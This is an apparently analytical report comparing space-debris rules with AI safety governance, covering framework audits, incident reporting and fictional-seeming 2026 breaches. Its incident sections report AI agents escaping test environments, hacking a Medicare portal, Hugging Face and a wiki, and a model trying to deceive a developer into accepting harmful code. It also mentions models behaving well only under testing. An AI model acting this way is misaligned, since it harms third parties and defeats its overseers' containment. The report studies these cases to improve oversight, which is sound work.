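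Scoring a company's framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company can also change the thresholds in its framework, whereas a satellite operator can't redefine its orbit after launch. An earlier draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained them.

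The auditors' independence also matters. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The paper discloses this and publishes its reasons for each score so that readers can check them. But a customer comparing frameworks would be safer relying on an assessor that had not advised any of the companies.

### The newest AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, with seven outside experts grading the evidence. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

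The index uses more kinds of evidence than Wang and colleagues did, including press reports, tests of how models behave and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. On the Seoul commitments, it lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so. For Anthropic, the index's source is the company's own survey answer, which is about as good as evidence as an operator's statement that it had emptied a satellite's tanks.

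The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also leaves out companies' spending on protecting model weights, because they seldom disclose it. A less obvious problem is that one indicator measures agreement with a policy rather than compliance with one. It is based on whether company leaders endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which the institute itself organised and no company had promised to sign.

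The index covers evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI had the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+ that reflected its broad testing and use of outside examiners. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The two highest-ranked developers in the index were thus involved in the kind of accident that matters most for shared infrastructure. A company can test more thoroughly than its rivals and still contain its agents badly, so these incidents don't make the grades wrong, but they show that a good grade for published practices is weak evidence about what happens inside a test.

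Better access to AI companies would make compliance easier to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors should see companies' private records, interview staff and examine models that only employees use. It defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The methods for the two highest levels don't yet exist, and the paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

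This resembles ESA's document reviews, except that ESA controls the projects it reviews. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a company can change a model within days. Several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though these organisations also have much of the expertise.

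### Logs held by other companies

For AI, the closest equivalent to tracking data is a pair of logs that the developer does not control. The cloud provider logs the outgoing connection, and the victim logs the same connection arriving. ESA similarly combines American and Russian catalogues, so it does not depend on one country's account.

These logs would cover less than radar does. If a developer has its own data centre, a reviewer would have only the victims' records, and an agent that disguises its origin may be hard to trace. Logs also contain customers' private information, so a reviewer would have to examine them under strict rules, whereas anyone can publish a satellite's orbit.

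Anyone who publishes figures from such logs should avoid counting the AI version of natural compliance. Suppose a developer runs a million test sessions in a year. In 980,000 of them, the agent has no outside connection, so it can't break into anyone's computer. Of the 20,000 sessions with a connection, 500 involve a task that would be easier if the agent broke in somewhere, and it does so in 50 of those.

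The developer can truthfully announce that 99.995% of its sessions passed without an incident. But agents broke in during 0.25% of the sessions in which they could have, and in 10% of those in which it would have helped them. Cutting the connection deserves credit as a precaution, like choosing a low orbit, but it provides no evidence about how an agent will behave once it has access. Of the three figures, the 0.25% may be the most practical to publish, because the developer can tell from logs whether a session had a connection, while deciding whether a break-in would have helped takes judgement.

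### Incident databases

A public database of incidents would let outsiders compare companies over time, but the number of entries depends on who reports. The Future of Life Institute's survey found that OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although laws such as California's now impose some reporting duties. New York's RAISE Act generally requires a report within 72 hours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and weaknesses. It did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared, so outsiders cannot use the announcement to judge any of them.

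If developers and outsiders report separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. With a incidents on the developer's list, b on the outsiders' list and m on both, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

Suppose a developer reports 40 break-ins, website owners report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer reported 12 of the 30 that website owners found, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all break-ins, the total would be 100. The two lists together contain 58 different break-ins, so about 42 would have gone unreported.

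The estimate assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. Serious break-ins are easier for both sides to notice, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. A dishonest developer could also report only the incidents that outsiders had already discovered. It might then appear to have reported 90% of its incidents while hiding every one that outsiders missed. The database should therefore record when each side first reported an incident, and count a developer's report only if it came before the developer learned of an outside complaint about it.

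### Repeat testing

Outsiders can also test the same models repeatedly, without the developer's help, once the models are on sale. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Knowing the cost of defeating a model's safeguards makes it much easier to judge a company's promise to keep them strong.

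Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on 1 December. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the company updates the results on a public leaderboard. Four of its five tests are public, so models' training data may already contain them. The fifth, developed by Artificial Analysis, checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

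A model that refuses dangerous requests may not stay inside a test environment. For example, an agent could refuse to help with any weapon and still break into a server to finish an ordinary task. The tracker described in Whitehead (2026), *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, is closer to what shared infrastructure needs because it measures how models behave as agents. In its results, the leading models differed widely, and those that anyone can download did worst.

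All of these tests cover models that outsiders can use, but the agents that entered Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI. Developers would have to let testers examine internal models too, preferably with the tools and permissions that the company's own staff give those models. Some models may also behave well only when they detect a test, so testers should compare their results with logs from real use. Tracking a dead satellite doesn't raise this problem, because observation doesn't change its orbit. Stelling and colleagues list the concealment of dangerous abilities among the reasons why AI is harder to manage than older technologies.

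## Responding when a rule is broken

The UN debris guidelines contain no procedure for dealing with a state that ignores them, and the AI pledges made since 2024 are little better, so governments, companies and victims have had to improvise. The breaches in orbit that drew the strongest protests were deliberate missile strikes by China, India and Russia, each on one of its own satellites. Other countries were tracking the wreckage within days. The AI breaches of 2026 were not intended by the developers, and one government took almost twelve weeks to learn that an agent had entered its computers.

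### Three satellites destroyed

An anti-satellite missile of this kind needs no explosive. It climbs into the satellite's path, and the collision breaks up both objects.

| | China, 11 January 2007 | India, 27 March 2019 | Russia, 15 November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | Microsat-R, launched two months earlier | Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet intelligence satellite |
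| Altitude | About 860 km | About 280 km | About 480 km |
| Tracked fragments | More than 3,500 | About 130 | About 1,800 |
| How long they last | About 60% were still in orbit after 19 years | Most fell within months, the last in 2022 | Nearly all fell within four years |

Some of India's fragments lasted for years because the collision threw them into stretched orbits. The low point of such an orbit stays near the height of the impact, but the high point can be more than a thousand kilometres higher. The fragment passes through thicker air only briefly on each lap, so drag takes much longer to bring it down.

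China carried out its test five months before COPUOS adopted the UN guidelines, so the test didn't break them. But China's space agency belonged to the IADC, whose 2002 guidelines already asked members to avoid deliberate destruction that leaves long-lived debris. The Chinese government kept silent for twelve days, then confirmed the test and said it was not aimed at any country. The US, Japan, Australia, Canada and the UK protested or asked for an explanation, but none imposed sanctions. A month after the test, Chinese delegates joined the consensus in the COPUOS subcommittee on a guideline against this kind of destruction.

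India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced his country's test on television the same day. Officials said India had to show it could defend its satellites, and that they had chosen a low altitude so the debris would fall within weeks. NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, called it a "terrible, terrible thing" to send fragments above the International Space Station. NASA suspended a joint working group with India's space agency, but the White House had NASA resume the work within about a week. The State Department expressed concern about debris and said it would keep cooperating with India.

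Russia's target orbited a little above the space station. The crew of seven, two of them Russian, sheltered in their docked capsules as the station passed near the debris. The Russian defence ministry confirmed the test a day later, said the fragments posed no threat, and pointed out that the US, China and India had done the same. The US, the EU, Japan and many other governments condemned the test, but the American and Russian agencies continued to run the station together.

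### What condemnation changed

Governments soon began to address debris when they justified these tests. China's statement in January 2007 dealt with fears of an arms race, not debris. In February 2008 the US shot down its own failed spy satellite, USA-193, at about 250 km. It gave advance notice, explained that a tank of toxic fuel might otherwise hit people on the ground, and stressed that the debris would fall quickly. The last of 174 tracked pieces came down about twenty months later. India and Russia also defended their tests partly by what would happen to the debris. These arguments fit the UN guideline's exception for low-altitude break-ups.

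A state can appeal to the right standard and still fail to meet it. The last fragment of India's debris stayed in orbit about three years longer than India had forecast, and Russia called its debris harmless after its own cosmonauts had sheltered from it.

Some evidence suggests that conduct changed too. China kept testing similar missiles but is not known to have hit another satellite, so its later tests left no comparable debris. The US and India both chose targets in very low orbits. Russia is a counterexample, since it chose a target at 480 km fourteen years after consenting to the guideline. China's restraint may also have had little to do with the protests, because one hit had proved the weapon worked and China had a growing fleet of satellites to protect.

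### The pledge not to test

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the US would stop conducting destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from Earth straight to their target. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, calling on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India and Pakistan were among those that abstained.

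The resolution is not binding, and a vote for it is not itself a pledge. Canada, Japan, Germany, the UK, South Korea, Australia and France had made the pledge by then. The number of pledging states reached 37 in 2023, once all the EU's members had joined.

Russia and China objected that a state could keep the pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests while building and deploying the missiles, and that this favored countries that had already tested them. They prefer a treaty against weapons in space. Their objection has some force, because the US had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and owned interceptors that could reach low orbits, so it gave up little. But a ban on possession would be much harder to verify than a ban on tests, because an anti-satellite missile in storage may look just like one built to stop other missiles.

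Less has changed than the number of pledges suggests. Four states have destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from Earth or from an aircraft, and only the US has promised to stop. Most of the other 36 states that made the pledge have no such missile, so they can keep their promise without doing anything, just as a satellite at 400 km meets the 25-year limit. Some, such as Japan and France, did give up a weapon they could have developed.

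No state is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the four years after Russia's test. This is weak evidence that the pledge works. There were four such interceptions in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021, including the American one, or one every 3.75 years. If they happened at random at that rate, the chance of a four-year period without any would be

e^(−4/3.75) ≈ 0.34

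or about one in three. It would take about eleven quiet years to bring the chance down to 5%. A gap of that length has already occurred once, between 2008 and 2019, when there was no pledge at all.

### The rocket stage that keeps breaking up

Accidental break-ups have drawn much less protest, though some leave longer-lasting debris than Russia's test did. China's Long March 6A rocket first flew in 2022. In November of that year, one of its upper stages broke up at more than 800 km after delivering its satellite, leaving over 500 tracked pieces. Another broke up at a similar height in August 2024, after releasing the first 18 satellites of a Chinese internet constellation. US Space Command initially counted more than 300 pieces, and the tracking company LeoLabs estimated at least 700. ESA lists Long March 6A fragments as a separate category in a chart of close approaches in 2025, as it does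 fragments from Fengyun-1C and from the two satellites that collided in 2009.

After the 2024 break-up, China's foreign ministry said the country had taken the necessary measures. China does not appear to have published a detailed explanation of the fault, and it kept flying the rocket.

Repeated faults account for much of the lasting harm. ESA counts an average of 9.8 accidental break-ups a year, but only 1.5 when it takes into account how long the fragments stay in orbit. Excluding break-ups with a systematic or unexplained cause reduces that figure to 0.4. About 73% of the break-ups with lasting effects therefore fit a known pattern or have no explanation, and ESA attributes the problem partly to "designs with known issues".

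Engineers can stop a pattern of failures if they share what they learn. In the 1970s, several second stages of the American Delta rocket exploded, some of them years after launch. NASA and the manufacturer traced the explosions to leftover propellant, and from 1981 operators burned it off at the end of each mission. Stages treated this way did not explode, and other countries adopted the practice.

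A regulator can also ground a rocket until the fault is found. When the upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 failed in July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration required an investigation, and the rocket did not fly for about two weeks. Foreign governments cannot ground the Long March 6A, but they could have protested as loudly as they did over Cosmos 1408. They would have had good reason, because an operator that keeps launching a stage with a known fault can no longer blame failures on bad luck.

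### What the Liability Convention can recover

A country whose property is damaged by a space object can claim compensation under the Liability Convention of 1972. It has to prove fault only if the damage happened in space. For damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay whether or not it was at fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If there is more than one launching state, the country can claim the full amount from any of them.

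Governments bring these claims against each other, so a company can recover nothing unless a government takes up its case. The claimant has one year to file, starting from the damage or from identifying the state responsible. If diplomats cannot settle the claim within another year, either side can demand a three-member commission. The commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it.

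The best-known claim came after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, fell on northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million, mainly for finding and removing radioactive wreckage. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

No country is publicly known to have recovered money for a collision in orbit. In March 2021 debris from a Russian rocket launched in 1996 hit a Chinese satellite, Yunhai 1-02. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell matched the two objects using public tracking data, so the source of the debris was fairly clear, which is unusual. China would still have had to show that Russia was at fault, and there is no public record of a claim.

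The owner of a satellite hit by a piece of Cosmos 1408 would have a stronger case. Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408 on purpose in an anti-satellite test, and a tribunal could treat the UN guideline as evidence of how a careful state behaves. The owner would still have to trace the fragment to that test.

The convention also defines damage narrowly, as death, injury and the loss of or damage to property. It does not clearly cover the fuel that operators use to avoid debris, and nobody can claim under it for harm to the orbit itself. If a weapons test forced 200 satellites to make two extra manoeuvres each, at a cost of $5,000 per manoeuvre in fuel and lost service (invented figures), their operators would lose $2 million and probably recover none of it. The convention is therefore a poor deterrent to weapons tests, whose main harm is the extra risk and trouble for everyone else in orbit.

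### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a data portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body.

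Documents released to the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled:

- 19 June: the agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after reviewing past agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff found the email.
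- 19 September: the news reached the prime minister's office.

The parliamentary documents and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) date the breach to June. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to 18 July, but the parliamentary documents are better evidence.

OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell the owner of the portal. A 72-hour reporting rule, like the one proposed earlier for the Paris signatories, would have removed most of the second delay but none of the first, because a company cannot report a breach it hasn't noticed. Better monitoring of the agents would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

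The harm was small. The portal held totals on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had seen no personal information. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also raised the breach in a speech to the UN. Three other government systems may have been affected.

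Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The government set up a taskforce and an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. The affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Victims are sometimes the first to notice a violation. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July, according to the AI Incident Database. In another case, a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers pressured anyone.

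### The British test in July

The July breach in Britain happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes seven models trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

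The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th and stopped every run within an hour. AISI then notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and helped it contact the users involved and remove what the agents had left behind. AISI also published its own account. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the incident on 4 August, so the public learned of it within a week of its discovery.

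AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and mistakes in some task descriptions made the challenge look impossible to complete within its limits. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It caught the agents through its general security system, three days after they started.

AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also looked for earlier breaches it might have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

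In October, AISI (2026) published a study of why the model behaved as it did. When the researchers replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 did not attack less often after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A warning in the instructions would therefore probably not have prevented the incident, which is a good reason to rely on containment. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the model's conduct to be severe.

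It is unclear who would have had to pay if the code had done damage. Anthropic made the model, but AISI chose the task and the conditions. The Record notes that the summer's incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure standards across the industry. The Liability Convention's rule for joint launches would be worth copying. The victim could claim the whole loss from either the developer or the tester, and the two could then settle how to divide it.

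### Stopping work to find the fault

OpenAI halted some of its own work twice in the months after the Hugging Face breach. It announced the first pause on 18 August, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources from training its most advanced models to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the breach itself and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

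The second pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

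OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October and links it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also monitors all internal use of models with tools.

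These changes are larger than any that followed the destruction of a satellite. They also slowed OpenAI down in a competitive industry, whereas the US gave up tests it had little need to repeat. A second pause within six weeks suggests that the first repairs were incomplete, although it may also mean that the company had become more willing to stop.

OpenAI alone decided whether the new safeguards were good enough and when to restart training, and outsiders could not see whether training had stopped. In 2024, by contrast, SpaceX needed the aviation regulator's consent before the Falcon 9 could fly again. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. If an independent body had to accept that documentation, a pause would work much more like the grounding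 of a rocket.

### A ladder of responses

Those who share orbits or AI systems can respond to a broken rule in four main ways besides fines and lawsuits. They can start with the mildest, like the successful communities Ostrom studied.

| Response | In orbit | In AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | India announced its test the same day; China took twelve days | AISI published within a week; OpenAI took twelve weeks to notify Australia |
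| Shared diagnosis | Engineers cured the Delta explosions; China has explained little about the Long March 6A | Outside investigators examined breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Suspended access | NASA briefly stopped some work with India; the US grounded the Falcon 9 | AISI cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models; OpenAI paused its own training |
| Exclusion | None | None known against a leading developer |

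AI developers have gone further than the spacefaring states in letting outsiders investigate; no foreign engineers are known to have had comparable access to the Long March 6A. OpenAI used METR after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement with METR to investigate earlier cases in which its models had reached the internet by mistake during tests. Anthropic's agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. That permission would have been useful at OpenAI, where the dispute over what staff could tell METR ended in dismissals. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company, under protocols that cover disputes and conversations with employees.

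The suspensions in the AI cases were self-imposed. In the space debris case, an outside party, NASA, suspended its work with India, but only for days, because the White House cared more about its relations with India than about the debris.

Excluding a country that breaks the rules has not been practical in space. Even the International Space Station's partners could hardly have excluded Russia, whose engines help keep the station in orbit.

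AI gatekeepers can exclude a user, but they may punish the wrong one. GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its terms of service, which would have given it grounds to ban the institute. But AISI had stopped the test within an hour of noticing the problem, warned GitHub and published what went wrong. If GitHub had banned AISI, the next tester to find an agent out of control on the site would have had good reason not to report it.

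## Revising rules that have become too weak

A debris rule can become too weak even if every operator follows it. Suppose operators retire 100 satellites a year, and each one falls exactly 25 years later, as late as the IADC guidelines allow. The number of dead satellites in orbit settles at 2,500. If operators retire 4,000 a year instead, it settles at 100,000. The collision rate rises with the square of the number of objects, so 40 times as many dead satellites hit one another 1,600 times as often. A 5-year limit would cut the number of dead satellites to 20,000, which is still eight times the original 2,500.

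Most large constellations do far better than this because their operators choose low orbits or bring satellites down early. The danger is that the rule does not require operators to do so.

### Projecting 200 years of debris

ESA simulates the next two centuries in low Earth orbit to see what would happen if present behaviour continued. The 2026 edition starts with the objects in ESA's database on 1 January 2025, including the mass, size and orbit of each. The software projects their orbits forward, adds new launches and explosions, and makes objects collide at random based on their probability of collision. Every collision adds fragments that can hit other objects. A few chance collisions early on can change the outcome, so ESA runs each scenario 100 times and compares the average with the individual runs.

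The main scenario assumes that operators carry on as they do now:

- Launches of ordinary satellites repeat the traffic of 2017 to 2025, and constellations grow according to their operators' public plans.
- Ordinary satellites work for eight years.
- Objects keep exploding at a rate taken from the past 18 years.
- Operators successfully dispose of 70% of rocket stages and 15% of ordinary satellites.
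- Constellations dispose of 90% of their satellites within 25 years, unless ESA has specific data about them.

Some of these assumptions are generous. The scenario assumes that constellation satellites with engines avoid every collision while they are working, and that 90% of constellation satellites are disposed of, a rate few constellations have operated long enough to prove. It is also pessimistic in assuming that ordinary operators don't improve their practices for 200 years. It is therefore a test of present habits and a poor forecast. In the scenario, the orbit becomes unstable and the collision rate grows exponentially.

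### Four times a chosen threshold

ESA reduces each simulation to a single risk index. For every object, it multiplies the probability of a shattering collision by how severe the result would be. It estimates severity by modelling the cloud of fragments and adding up the chances that the cloud would hit each of a representative set of working satellites over 25 years. If present behaviour continues, the index after 200 years is about four times the level ESA treats as sustainable.

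That level comes from another simulation, with 2014 launch traffic and 90% of satellites meeting the 25-year limit. ESA chose 2014 because it was the last year before small satellites and constellations transformed launch traffic. It acknowledges that any such target is "a subjective choice", and compares its own to the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C limit on global warming. A different base year might have given an answer of three times or six times.

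The fourfold figure also can't show how much of the problem a stricter rule would solve. The two simulations differ in the number of launches, the disposal rates and the debris already in orbit, and a shorter time limit would not directly change any of them. ESA concludes that a 90% disposal rate will not reduce the amount of debris, and that the rate must approach 100%.

In a separate scenario, nobody launches anything after 2025. Explosions fade away over 18 years, because 95% of the relevant kind happen within 18 years of launch. The debris still increases, because abandoned rocket stages and satellites keep colliding at heights where drag is too weak to clear the fragments. Inactive objects account for 96% of ESA's present risk index, and spent rocket stages alone for about 65%. These shares assume that operators will dispose of 90% of the satellites now working, so they may understate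 the risk from those satellites. But since debris grows even without launches, no revision of the rules for new missions can stabilise the orbit unless somebody also removes old objects.

### How the limits changed

| Date | Body | Main change | Longest stay in low Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NASA | Safety standard for its own missions | 25 years |
| October 2002 | IADC | First guidelines | 25 years |
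| December 2007 | UN General Assembly | Endorsed the seven guidelines | No figure |
| June 2019 | COPUOS | Guidelines on long-term sustainability | No figure |
| March 2020 | IADC | Target rates for successful disposal | 25 years |
| June 2021 | IADC | Targets on geostationary disposal, break-ups and re-entry risk | 25 years |
| September 2022 | FCC | Shorter limit for satellites it licenses | 5 years |
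| November 2023 | ESA | Shorter limit for its own projects | 5 years |
| January 2025 | IADC | New section on constellations | 25 years |

COPUOS took most of a decade to produce the 2019 sustainability guidelines. The 21 voluntary guidelines cover national regulation, safe operations, international cooperation and research. They encourage states to look for new ways to manage debris in the long term, but they do not shorten the time that a dead satellite may stay in orbit.

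ESA's 2023 standard adds a condition to the 5-year limit. Between the end of its mission and re-entry, a spacecraft must have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding with anything larger than 1 cm. A large satellite that would take four years to fall through a crowded orbit could meet the time limit but exceed the collision limit. Using both limits is better than using a time limit alone, because the collision limit becomes stricter as the orbit fills up, without anyone having to revise it.

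Under the fourth revision of the IADC guidelines (2025), operators should keep the satellites of a constellation apart from one another and from other constellations. They should test experimental or unreliable satellites in sparsely used orbits from which the satellites will soon fall. Operators should also limit the combined risk to people on the ground from many re-entries, and make small objects easier to track. The revision keeps the minimum rate of successful disposal at 90% and adds a goal of 99%.

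The IADC kept the 25-year maximum, although it wants the time to be "as short as practicable". For large constellations, it adds only that a shorter stay or a higher success rate "may be necessary". It notes that many operators already bring satellites down within weeks or months, so the guideline lags behind what the better operators do.

COPUOS appears never to have amended its 2007 guidelines, although they provide for review and revision in light of new findings. The IADC's 2025 text still refers only to the 2007 version. Governments that look up the latest IADC guidelines, as the UN text suggests, will find the new advice on constellations, but COPUOS has not adopted it.

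### Why agreement came late

The 25-year limit was a compromise from the start. In *Space debris modelling and IADC lessons learned*, the Italian debris researcher Rossi calls it a "pragmatic engineering threshold" based on long simulations, and compares it to the EU's rule that government deficits should not exceed 3% of national income. The 3% figure came from assuming debt of 60% of national income and growth of 5% a year, since 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. If growth slows, a 3% deficit no longer keeps debt steady. The 25-year limit likewise balanced the growth of debris against the fuel operators would have to carry. In one set of simulations, sending satellites straight into the atmosphere required a change in speed about 24% larger on average than leaving them in orbits that decayed within 25 years.

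The agencies knew early on that constellations might upset this balance. In November 1998, an IADC working group planned simulations of constellations with 50 and 350 satellites, at 800 and 1,400 km. But the guidelines did not get a section on constellations until 26 years later, when Starlink already had thousands of satellites in orbit.

The decision procedure is a better explanation. All thirteen IADC agencies must agree to a change, and a shorter limit is harder for some to meet than for others, depending on how high their satellites fly and whether the satellites have engines. Any agency that prefers the old limit can keep it by not agreeing to a new one. Rossi adds that political changes have made the committee's work harder. COPUOS has the same difficulty with 110 members.

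The bodies that acted first needed fewer people to agree. The FCC could act by a vote of its commissioners, and ESA's standard binds only ESA projects. NASA had similar freedom when it set its limit in 1995, and the IADC took seven years to adopt the same one. The FCC shortened its limit more than four years ago, and the IADC has not done the same.

### A head start for leaders or a low floor for everyone

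One could count this history as a success for soft law. The UN guidelines never prevented anyone from doing more, so the FCC and ESA could tighten their rules without asking COPUOS. A treaty might have been harder to improve, since states have never amended the Outer Space Treaty. ESA has also gathered allies outside the UN through its Zero Debris Charter, whose voluntary targets include clearing the busy orbits with at least 99% success. Lemmens, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Debris Introduction*, count 231 signatories from 34 countries.

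On a less favourable reading, the guidelines fixed a low standard shortly before the number of working satellites rose almost ninefold, between the end of 2018 and November 2026. During those years, a government that wanted to attract space companies could keep a 25-year limit, or none, and truthfully say that it followed the international guidelines.

Both readings are partly right, since soft law gave the leaders freedom but required little of anyone else. But the low standard may have done less harm than it seems. Among satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg that recently ended their missions, about 92% met the 25-year limit and 88% met the 5-year limit. A 5-year limit would therefore have put another 4% in breach, while 8% were already breaking the 25-year limit. For satellites of this size, getting operators to obey the existing limit would have achieved more than shortening it.

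### Safety frameworks that one company can rewrite

AI developers have the opposite problem, because they write their own safety frameworks and can change them without asking anyone. The IADC has issued five editions of its guidelines since 2002, while the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them within nineteen weeks.

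*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and that the company promised to pause if it could not provide them. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped this promise, the most important of these revisions. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

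Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will follow some of the industry-wide recommendations only if it is confident that its competitors are following them too.

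This is close to the reasoning of the small satellite operator that will not pay for disposal unless others do, but Anthropic also argues that acting alone could make the world less safe. The argument is plausible, though it also suits a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The new version no longer promises to stop when the risks become too great, but it does add some duties. Anthropic must publish reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and grade its own progress towards public safety goals.

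OpenAI's rules became stricter in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, but requires them during development only at the higher "Critical" level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still inside the company, so only the framework's weaker requirements for development applied to them.

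On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was also tightening agents' network access and permissions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

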